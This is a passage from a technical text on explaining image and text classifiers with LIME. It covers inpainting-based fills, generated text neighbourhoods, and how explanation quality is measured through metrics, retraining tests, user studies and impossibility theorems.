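Widening the holes cannot solve the problem when an object covers several patches, because the remaining patches still show what is missing. Suppose an object covers four patches and the classifier returns the share of the object that is visible. With black fills and equal weights, each patch has a coefficient of 0.25. If the generator completes the object whenever at least one of the four patches remains, the output is 1 on every copy except those that lack all four. This is the same as the detector for which any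 one patch suffices, so each coefficient is $2^{1-4} = 0.125$. The four coefficients now add up to 0.5 instead of 1, while an equally decisive object within a single patch still gets a coefficient of 1.

### How realistic the copies are

Lindl and colleagues measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. InceptionV3 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, the activations of its last pooling layer. If these have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the altered ones, then

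$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

When each image is represented by a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the altered ones have mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, the FID is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. A lower FID means the two collections are more similar.

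For 10,000 photographs with five altered copies each, the FID (lower is more realistic) was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME's mean colour and 56.5 for LIME-G, which uses DeepFill. By this measure, DeepFill's copies were less realistic than flat patches of colour, so using a generative model does not guarantee realistic images. The feathers in the background may be part of the reason. Lindl and colleagues also used a reimplementation of DeepFill, which may not match the original in quality.

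A low FID does not show that anything is missing from the copies. The copies came from the same photographs as the real images in the comparison, so a generator that restored every removed patch perfectly would have an FID of 0, and all coefficients would also be 0. Part of LILI's advantage could come from rose hips that LaMa put back.

### Whether the explanations improved

To compare explanations, Lindl and colleagues used the saliency metric. It discards every patch whose coefficient is below a threshold, crops the image to the smallest rectangle around the rest, enlarges this crop to the classifier's input size, and records the class probability $p$. If the crop covers a share $a$ of the image, the score is

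$$s = \log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p.$$

Lower scores are better because they mean a small crop is enough for a confident classification. A crop of 20% of the image with $p = 0.8$ scores $-1.61 + 0.22 = -1.39$, and the whole image with the same probability scores 0.22. The lowest possible score is about −3. Lindl and colleagues tried 20 thresholds for each explanation and kept the best score.

Unlike tests that remove patches, the metric has the advantage of not replacing any pixels with an artificial colour. But it uses the explanation only to choose a rectangular crop. If the classifier relies on two small cues in opposite corners, the crop for a correct explanation must cover almost the entire image, so the explanation scores badly.

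| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean saliency score, best margin | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Agreement between runs | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7 to 9.2 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

The difference of 0.19 between LILI and LIME corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. The scores come from only 100 images and vary widely, with the middle half of LILI's scores spanning more than 1. Lindl and colleagues don't report a test of the per-image differences. They tried four margins, and LILI scored best at 3 pixels but LIME-G at 8, where it beat LILI by −1.74 to −1.69. Picking LILI's best result from four on the same images also favours it over LIME, which had only one result.

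Kendall's coefficient of concordance measures agreement between runs. It is 1 if ten runs rank the ten most important patches identically and 0 if the rankings show no overall agreement. Inpainting lowers agreement because the content it puts in a gap depends on which other patches are missing. A surrogate that is linear in $z$ cannot model this dependence, so its errors are larger and its coefficients less certain.

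All of these results are for one classifier, InceptionV3, which also supplied the activations for the FID. LILI improved the realism of the copies far more clearly than it improved the explanations.

### Changing the whole image at once

A generator that fills randomly chosen patches rarely changes all of a person's hair, because some of the hair usually stays visible. Ademi and colleagues' method, POMELO, therefore generates a new version of the whole picture, using two kinds of generator in turn.

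A normalizing flow is a network that can be run in both directions. It converts a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $u$ that resembles random noise, and converts any such list back into a picture. POMELO mixes the original's list with a random one, $u^*$:

$$\tilde u = (1 - \lambda)\,u + \lambda\,u^*.$$

It draws a separate $\lambda$ for each number, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, so a typical copy lies about halfway between the original and a random face. The second generator, a diffusion model, turns noise into pictures in many small steps. POMELO runs it backwards to find the noise that corresponds to the original, then forwards again with a little added randomness.

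These copies have no list of removed patches, so POMELO cannot use a binary vector. Instead, each patch gets a number between 0 and 1 for how well it survived:

$$r_j = 1 - \frac{\text{distance between patch } j \text{ in the original and in the copy}}{\text{largest possible distance}}.$$

If a patch has brightness 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the copy has 0.5, the largest possible distance is 0.8 and $r_j = 1 - 0.3/0.8 = 0.625$. The surrogate is linear in these values, which do not indicate the direction of a change. When the class is "blond", making blond hair slightly lighter or slightly darker can produce the same $r_j$ but very different classifier outputs.

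Ademi and colleagues require the copies to resemble real images (distribution alignment), lead to varied predictions (diversity), and stay close to the original (locality). Diversity and locality conflict. A generator that returned the original every time would be perfectly local and realistic but useless, because the prediction would never change.

POMELO was tested on a network that classifies celebrities' hair colour in 64 by 64 pixel pictures. The alignment score measures how far each picture's internal representation in a face network lies from those of the training pictures, adjusted for how spread out the training representations are. Lower scores mean more typical pictures.

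| Pictures | Score |
|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Unaltered photographs | 413 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Inpainted patches | 418 |
| Mean colour | 423 |
| Blur | 496 |
| Grey | 611 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 640 |
| Black | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

Portraits with black patches scored as less typical than pictures of animals and vehicles. The patches also pushed the predictions towards "black hair", a clear case of a fill acting as evidence for a class. But portraits filled with the mean colour, LIME's default, scored almost the same as unaltered photographs. In such small pictures a patch has only about 60 to 120 pixels, so its average colour approximates its content well. On this dataset, realism alone gives little reason to replace the default.

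Diversity is the entropy of the predicted classes, $-\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$, which is 0 if all copies fall in one class. The diffusion model had the highest value, 1.48. If the logarithm is natural, five equally common classes would give 1.61, so the copies of one person's portrait were spread almost evenly over blond, black, grey, brown and bald. That seems a large neighbourhood for a local explanation.

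The flow's explanations overlapped more with hand-drawn outlines of the hair than LIME's did. People expect a hair-colour classifier to use the hair, but Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap does not measure what the classifier uses. In tests that remove pixels, each fill did best when the test used the same fill. Explanations made with mean colour were about ten times as stable as those made with the generators. Making 1,000 copies took about 2 seconds with the simple fills, 5 with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model. POMELO's copies do not depend on the patches, so the user can try different divisions of the image without generating new copies. Unlike LIME, the generators need the classifier's training data or similar data.

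Changing everything together also makes it harder to assign credit. In a hypothetical example from Ademi and colleagues, every blond celebrity has blue eyes, so the generator would always change hair and eyes together, and POMELO would highlight both. Suppose the classifier uses only the hair, with output $0.2 + 0.6\,r_{\text{hair}}$, and $r_{\text{eyes}}$ always equals $r_{\text{hair}}$. Ridge regression then gives each a coefficient of 0.3, the same even split that conditional removal produces for two features that are always equal. Ademi and colleagues consider highlighting both features useful for finding spurious correlations, but it does not show whether the classifier uses the correlation as a shortcut.

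### Realism without a generator

Milder alterations keep the altered copies close to real photographs with less computation. Kleinlein and colleagues added noise to the chosen patches, blurred them or changed their contrast, because ordinary photographs have such defects too. They also weighted the copies by MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, instead of LIME's cosine distance. They explained a vision transformer's predictions for 25 pictures and for noisy, blurred or contrast-changed versions of them. The explanations for a picture and its distorted version were always closer on average with the MS-SSIM weights than with cosine distance. With cosine distance, altering the patches in the same way as the distorted picture helped, but this advantage disappeared with the MS-SSIM weights.

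A mild alteration leaves much of the evidence in place. Halving a patch's contrast around its own average moves each pixel half as far as the mean-colour fill does, so for a classifier that is linear in the pixels, every coefficient is half as large. Like the mean-colour fill, it preserves the patch's average colour, so the explanation can't show whether the classifier relies on that colour. As in Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez's experiment, the explanations may also agree better only because their coefficients are smaller. Kleinlein and colleagues note that stronger distortions hide more but make the picture less natural.

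Another approach keeps the unrealistic copies but reduces their influence. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that each copy comes from the original data distribution. They multiply the classifier's output by this estimate, called the inlier score $s$.

Multiplying an output by $s$ is different from giving it less weight in the fit. If a classifier returns 0.9 for a copy with $s = 0.2$, a weight of 0.2 would reduce that copy's influence but keep the value 0.9. Multiplication changes the value to 0.18, as though the classifier had given the class a low score. A classifier that returns 0.9 for every picture uses none of the patches. But if blackening the first of two patches lowers the inlier score by 0.4 and blackening the second lowers it by 0.2, the surrogate's coefficients are 0.36 and 0.18, which reflect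 only how strange each black patch looks.

Weighting avoids this error but, like a narrow bandwidth, cannot supply copies that the sampling never produced.

### Filling gaps in a sentence

For text, a masked language model such as BERT can serve as the inpainting network. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim et al., 2020) introduces input marginalization, which averages the classifier's output over the words that such a model suggests, weighted by their probabilities. This average is $\bar f(z)$ with words as the contents.

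The restaurant review "the desserts were very bland" can serve as an example. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Word in the gap | Probability of the word | Output for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| sweet | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| dry | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| bland | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The average is 0.32, so removing "bland" lowers the output by 0.67. Now suppose the review continues "and we sent them back". With that context, the language model will suggest mostly negative words, and the average might be 0.9. The importance of "bland" then falls to 0.09, even if the classifier ignores the rest of the sentence, because most of the replacements express the same judgement.

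LIME also removes many words at once, and filling each gap separately can produce nonsensical combinations. In "the ▢ were very ▢", "rooms" and "spicy" are each plausible alone but make no sense together. This may be one reason averaging over suggested words lowered accuracy so much in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

Other methods generate whole sentences. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) presents XPROA, a revised version of *XPROAX* (2021). XPROA builds the neighbourhood using an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one turns a sentence into a list of 128 numbers and the other turns such a list back into a sentence.

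1. Find the 20 closest real texts that the classifier puts in the opposite class.
2. Mix the lists of two of these texts in different proportions, which yields new points between them.
3. Mix each new point that is still in the opposite class with the original text, and turn the results into sentences.
4. Repeat with the closest sentences of the opposite class, then keep the closest ones from both classes.

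The surrogate is linear in the words of all these sentences, so words that are not in the original can also get coefficients. In one example, a neural network classified "the desserts were very bland" as negative with a probability of 0.99. The sentences generated from it included "the desserts were very good", which the network classified as positive with a probability of 0.91, and "the beers were very good" (0.93). "The rooms were very good" got only 0.56, and the network classified "the sausage were very good" as negative.

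Cai and colleagues checked the training data and found that both nouns occurred fewer than 20 times in 20,000 reviews. "Rooms" was twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, and "sausage" more than four times as common. The network had apparently learned to associate them with negative reviews. Deleting words from the original sentence could not have revealed this, since neither noun is in it. For the same reason, the finding describes how the classifier behaves on similar reviews but does not explain why it classified the desserts review as negative.

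On Yelp reviews and this network, XPROA's surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.86, compared with 0.76 for LIME. Editing the text according to the explanation lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.83 with XPROA and 0.51 with LIME. This second comparison is unfair to LIME, because XPROA could insert new words such as "good", while LIME's explanation covers only words from the original. XPROA took about 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.02 for LIME, and its explanations of similar sentences were less consistent than LIME's.

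The texts in these experiments were either titles or at most 16 words long, and *XPROAX* notes that close neighbours are harder to generate for longer texts.

### What the generator adds to the explanation

XPROA's results depend heavily on the autoencoder. On Amazon review titles, replacing it with a more common type reduced the drop in confidence from 0.57 to 0.33, slightly less than LIME's 0.34. For "stay the hell away from this book", the replacement autoencoder produced neighbours unrelated to the original, such as "where s roy with the rest?", so a surrogate fitted to them could not explain the prediction.

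Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, object that generative methods explain one black box with another that may be more complicated. Their alternative, XPROB, uses no neural network. It starts from real reviews of the opposite class and inserts words from the original where they best fit the neighbouring words, according to counts from 20,000 reviews. On Yelp reviews classified by BERT, its explanations lowered the confidence by 0.76, compared with 0.77 for XPROAX and 0.37 for LIME.

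XPROB's sentences are often ungrammatical, however. One of its neighbours for the desserts review was "were the very bland: desserts". If such sentences lead to equally good scores, fluent grammar probably does not explain the generative methods' advantage over LIME. The new words and the examples from the opposite class are more likely causes.

The objection about black boxes is also less serious than it sounds, because anyone can read the generated copies without understanding the network that made them. A biased generator is harder to detect, since each copy may look perfectly normal. Take a classifier that returns 0.9 if a photograph contains a dog and 0.1 otherwise, and a generator that has seen many dogs in snow. When it fills the gap left by the dog, it may paint another dog:

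| Patches kept | Chance of a dog in the filled picture | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| dog and snow | 1 | 0.90 |
| only dog | 1 | 0.90 |
| only snow | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.18 |

With equal weights, the dog gets a coefficient of 0.56 and the snow 0.16, although the classifier never uses snow. If another generator, trained on more pictures of sled dogs, puts a dog in 80% of the gaps surrounded by snow, the coefficients become 0.44 and 0.28 for the same classifier and photograph.

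LaMa was trained on scenes and faces, so it may tend to fill gaps with scenery even where an object would be more plausible. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generative fills impose too much regularity on the image. It instead combines FIDO with knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the correlations among the original ones. A simpler precaution is to run LIME again with a second generator. In the dog example, this would reveal the difference between 0.16 and 0.28 for the snow, but it would require another 1,000 fills and queries. It would not help if both generators had been trained on the same pictures.

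## How to test whether an explanation is right

Inpainting and other realistic fills are worth using only if they produce better explanations, and experiments have defined "better" in different ways. An explanation can be right in four senses: the surrogate fits the classifier's outputs, repeated runs agree, the highlighted parts matter to the classifier, or people can use the result. An explanation that is right in one of these senses may still fail the next.

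### Four meanings of "right"

These invented outputs are from a "dog" classifier applied to a photograph with two patches, a dog and some snow. The realistic fill replaces the snow with grass and the dog with scenery.

| Patches kept | Black fill | Realistic fill |
|---|---|---|
| dog and snow | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only dog | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| only snow | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A linear surrogate for two patches has three parameters, an intercept and one coefficient per patch, so it fits any three of the four black-filled copies perfectly. If a run doesn't sample the copy with neither patch, the coefficients are 0.8 for the dog and 0.6 for the snow. If it doesn't sample the copy with only the dog, they are 0.8 and 0. $R^2$ is 1 in both runs, even though they give the snow very different coefficients.

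With all four copies and equal weights, every run gives 0.5 for the dog and 0.3 for the snow. The runs now agree, but the 0.3 comes entirely from the classifier's reaction to black paint. The snow is irrelevant to this classifier in real photographs, because the output stays at 0.9 when grass replaces the snow.

With realistic fills, the values are 0.8 and 0, so the explanation now identifies the patch that matters. But it can still mislead. If the classifier responds to the dog's collar, which is in the same patch, a user will wrongly expect the classifier to recognise a dog without a collar.

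### Deletion and insertion

The usual way to check whether the highlighted parts matter is to remove them. A deletion test starts from the original image, removes the patches one by one from highest-ranked to lowest, and records the classifier's output after each step. An insertion test starts with all patches removed and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

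For example, a classifier might return 0.1 for an empty image and add 0.5 for a dog's head, 0.2 for its body, 0.1 for snow and nothing for trees. An explanation that ranks the four patches in this order produces two curves:

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The score is the area under the curve when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. Each step covers a quarter of the axis and contributes the average of the outputs at its two ends, so the deletion score is

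$$\frac14\left(\frac{0.9+0.4}{2}+\frac{0.4+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}+\frac{0.1+0.1}{2}\right)=0.30.$$

The insertion score is 0.70.

Deleting patches from the top of a ranking produces the same images as restoring them from the bottom, only in the opposite order. The deletion score is therefore also the insertion score of the reversed ranking, provided that both tests use the same fill and the same steps. This makes it easier to read the scores that Telnoff and colleagues report for scanned documents:

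| Division of the page | $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text boxes only | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| SLIC | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Quickshift | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one patch | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

Quickshift has the second-lowest deletion score of the nine divisions, but its insertion score is almost the same, so its ranking did barely better than the reverse ranking would have. The probability presumably collapses as soon as a few patches turn black, whichever they are. In the last row, the reverse ranking would have scored twice as well as the actual one, even though that row's surrogate had the highest $R^2$ of the nine.

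The scores also depend on how the classifier combines its evidence. If an image has four patches and the classifier needs two of them together, a perfect ranking has a deletion score of 0.125. If either of the two is enough, a perfect ranking scores 0.375, because the output stays at 1 until both are removed. Comparing deletion scores between classifiers therefore doesn't show which has the better explanations. The score also depends only on the order of the patches, so it doesn't reveal coefficients that are far too large or too small.

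### Testing with the same fill

Deletion and insertion tests must replace a removed patch with something, as LIME does. If both use black, the test checks the explanation against the same classifier responses to black patches that produced it.

Classifier B from the earlier example looks for a dog in real photographs but for snow as soon as part of the image is black. LIME with black fill ranks the snow first, and LIME with realistic fills ranks the dog first. Their deletion scores (lower is better) depend on the fill in the test:

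| Ranking | Test with black fill | Test with realistic fill |
|---|---|---|
| snow first | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| dog first | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Each explanation gets the best score on the test that uses its own fill (the values that replace removed pixels or words), and the margin is the same each time. The test can't show which fill is better, because someone has to choose a fill before running it.

Ademi and colleagues observed this pattern on the hair-colour classifier. They call the measure "descriptive accuracy" and computed it with five replacements: black, grey, the patch's mean colour, blur and inpainting. They replaced pixels in order of importance until they had replaced half the image. Since all pixels in a patch share one coefficient, they ordered the pixels within each patch randomly and ran the test ten times per explanation to average out the effect of that order.

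Ademi and colleagues are therefore reluctant to draw firm conclusions from these scores and call for new measures. They still argue for inpainting as the replacement in the test, because it accounts for how features depend on each other. But this choice favors explanations made with inpainting. It also makes the insertion test hard to interpret, since the inpainting model has to generate almost the entire face at the start, and the first output depends on what it generates.

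Running the test with several different fills partly solves this problem. If a ranking scores well with black, blur and inpainted content, the result is less likely to reflect the classifier's unusual reaction to any one of them. The cropping score used for LILI needs no fill.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which deals with unfamiliar fills by training a new classifier on inputs that contain them.

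1. Explain the classifier's output on every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with a constant colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A large drop counts in favour of the explanation method.

The new classifier was trained on images containing the fill, so a drop in accuracy is unlikely to be due merely to unfamiliar images. Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

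But ROAR measures whether the removed pixels contained information that the rest of the image lacks, not whether the original classifier used them. In the earlier case of two features that are always equal, the classifier used only $x_1$, so the correct explanation attributes the prediction to $x_1$ alone. When $x_1$ is removed, a new classifier can learn the same task from $x_2$, so accuracy stays at 100% and the correct explanation fails the test. An explanation that named both features would pass, because removing both would leave nothing to learn from.

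The newsgroup messages are a real case. Without the headers, the classifier found other clues, although the original had certainly relied on "Posting".

The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class. If an explanation method highlights the top of the image for one class and the bottom for another, the new classifier can tell the classes apart by where the constant colour is. Accuracy then stays high even if the removed pixels were important.

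### Classifiers with a known answer

A more direct test is to explain a classifier when researchers already know which features it uses. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on decision trees and logistic regressions that were trained on book and DVD reviews and used at most ten words per review. LIME's explanations, which also listed ten words, recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. The simpler procedure from the newsgroup experiment did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's output.

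This is good evidence that LIME works for classifiers that only count words, because deleting a word sets its count to zero, which is an ordinary input for such a classifier. It is weak evidence that LIME works for a neural network whose training images contained no black patches.

In another test of LIME, researchers planted a shortcut by adding ten artificial words to the data, each of which appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the final test data, the words were equally common in both classes, so they no longer helped with classification. Pairs of random forests had nearly identical accuracy when the words were predictive but differed by at least 5 percentage points on the final test data. A simulated user saw explanations from both forests and chose the one that seemed to depend less on the artificial words. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest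 more often than a cruder procedure did.

The simulated user knew which words were artificial, but in practice nobody supplies such a list. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted artefacts in image data, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, which scores parts of the input as LIME does; concept activation, which measures the influence of a concept chosen by a person; and rankings of the training examples that mattered most. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know the artefact in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

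Highlighting patches cannot show that a classifier relies on blur or a sepia tone. If the explanation highlights a piece of blurred background, the reader cannot tell that the blur matters rather than the scenery.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature attributions sometimes falsely indicated that a model relied on an artefact. Such false alarms matter a great deal if shortcuts are rare. Suppose that one classifier in ten has a shortcut, and that explanations raise suspicion about 80% of these and 30% of the others. Then about 77% of the classifiers under suspicion have no shortcut.

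*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also studies unknown shortcuts but reaches a more optimistic conclusion, stated in its subtitle, that "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective" at detecting them. Tests of this kind compare explanations of models trained with and without the shortcut. A measurable difference shows that the explanations contain a trace of the shortcut, but someone with only one classifier has no shortcut-free model to compare it with.

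### What people do with explanations

The best-known human study of LIME used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course looked at ten of a classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without explanations and then with them. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

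| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the same photographs a second time without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow anyway, especially as the questions prompted them to look for a pattern. The shortcut was also visible and easy to name, and almost half of the students had thought of it before seeing an explanation. The study therefore supports LIME in the easiest case, where a user already suspects the shortcut or recognises it at once.

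The same researchers tested whether explanations help people repair a classifier. They showed ten crowd workers ten explanations each from the newsgroup classifier, with ten words per explanation, and asked them to mark words the classifier should ignore. The researchers then retrained the classifier without each worker's marked words, which produced ten new versions. Five more workers repeated the task for each version, and after a third round there were 250 versions. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy on the separate collection of web pages rose considerably.

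This test measures something people want, a classifier that works better on new text. But the workers also used their own knowledge of which words relate to religion. They might have improved the classifier with just a list of its most influential words, and the coefficients didn't need to be accurate as long as the bad words appeared somewhere.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. In one test, participants studied examples with explanations and then predicted the classifier's outputs on new inputs. They saw no explanations for the new inputs, because highlighted words can give away the predicted class. In another test, participants saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input.

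One user study compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchors, on text and tabular data. LIME clearly helped people with tabular data but not with text. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped. The high ratings for SAM's object-shaped patches are therefore weak evidence that the patches help people understand a classifier.

Newer evidence on images is also discouraging. In a 2023 experiment cited by Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, people had to tell real faces from artificial ones, and heat maps made from an AI system's internal activations did not change their decisions.

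### Models that predict alike

Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to know whether explanations of a model can reveal how people judge images. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how real they looked. Six large pretrained networks, which were left unchanged, turned the images into lists of numbers, and a small network on top of each learned to predict the average rating. The researchers trained each small network ten times, with different random seeds and data splits.

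The output here is a rating instead of a class probability, but LIME works the same way. Each image was divided into at most 150 SLIC patches and copied 1,200 times, with each patch having a 70% chance of staying in each copy. Removed patches were filled with the image's average colour.

The second column below gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. People tend to rate images of high technical quality as more realistic, so the third column gives this correlation with the effect of quality removed. The last column gives the average correlation between LIME's maps for different training runs of the same network.

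| Network | Correlation with ratings | With quality removed | Agreement of LIME maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

LIME's maps agreed well between runs of the same network, partly because the runs shared the large pretrained part. Maps from different networks agreed only weakly, even for DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, which predicted the ratings about equally well. The two VGG networks agreed most, but they had mostly learned to predict technical quality. Their maps were as stable between runs as the other networks' maps, so checking stability would not have revealed that they had learned the wrong thing.

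Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that successful prediction doesn't make a model's explanations good evidence about human judgement. This is convincing, but the disagreement between LIME's explanations of different networks doesn't show that LIME was wrong about any of them. Networks can reach the same accuracy using different evidence, and correct explanations should then differ.

The explanations can also differ because of the fill. A model that predicts how real an image looks may well lower its rating when flat coloured patches appear, and each network may react to them differently. The study used only one fill for LIME, so it cannot separate this effect from real differences in what the networks use. A linear surrogate also reproduced the outputs only moderately well, with an average $R^2$ between 0.44 and 0.60.

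Averaging all 60 trained models gave the best predictions, with a correlation of 0.73. LIME's surrogates for this combined model had a higher $R^2$, about 0.6 to 0.7, but the better fit did not guarantee a correct ranking, since LIME's maps correlated only at about 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by masking small squares directly. Re Depaolini and Hasson decided that LIME could not replace the direct method, even though that method took several hours per image.

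### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some researchers have tried to prove that explanations must fail. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes a little, for example whether it rises or falls. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores of all features add up to the output on the input minus the average output on a baseline, such as a black image.
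- Linearity means that if the classifier adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole classifier.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that features can take many values, that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user asks about, and that the possible models include a wide range of piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do.

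Under these assumptions, every rule for answering the user's question from the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

In a test of whether the output falls when the feature increases, sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a fall, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting one when the output rises. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and the theorem rules out any better combination. The guarantee must hold for the worst model in the class, so a method may still do better on the models people actually train.

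Suppose three classifiers depend only on the brightness of one patch, which is 0.5 in the photograph. If the patch becomes slightly brighter, the first classifier's output rises, the second's falls and the third's stays the same. All three return 0.6 both for the photograph and when the patch is black. A complete and linear method with a black baseline gives the patch a score of $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ for all three classifiers, so the score cannot distinguish them.

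Bilodeau and colleagues list LIME among the methods that lack these properties, so the theorem doesn't formally cover it. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the total change in output. In the woven-cloth example, ten coefficients add up to about 0.02, but the output drops from 1 to 0 when all the patches are off.

The small example nevertheless shows a limitation of LIME too. With black fill, all three classifiers return 0.6 on every copy, so the patch gets a coefficient of zero each time. This is correct in that blackening the patch has no effect. But the coefficient doesn't show what would happen if the patch were slightly darker or showed grass instead of snow, because LIME with a fixed fill tests only the original patch and its replacement.

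Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested how well explanation methods could tell whether increasing a feature raises the output and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

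The image results are weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it, because these experiments treated each pixel as a feature and added random noise to all pixels instead of switching patches off. The surrogate also had only 100 noisy copies to learn from, far fewer than the number of pixels.

Other impossibility results depend on correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents very simple functions with a single group of correlated features for which per-feature scores already fail, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Its proof uses the Rashomon property, the existence of equally good models that rely on different features. For example, if two features are always equal, one training run may produce a classifier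 that uses $x_1$ and another may produce one that uses $x_2$. The correct ranking then differs between the two classifiers. This limits how well a single ranking can describe all good models, but each classifier can still have its own correct explanation.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a precise question and then querying the model directly. Their simplest test of whether a model is sensitive to a feature is to try random values within the range of interest and check whether the output changes. In their example, the output changes by more than 1% when the features change by up to 5%, and the model's output cannot change faster than its input. Detecting this for ten pixels at once with over 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 queries. By their formula, five queries are enough for a single feature. A user who already suspects that a classifier relies on snow can therefore test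 this with a handful of edited photographs, but searching all possible combinations of pixels quickly requires too many queries.
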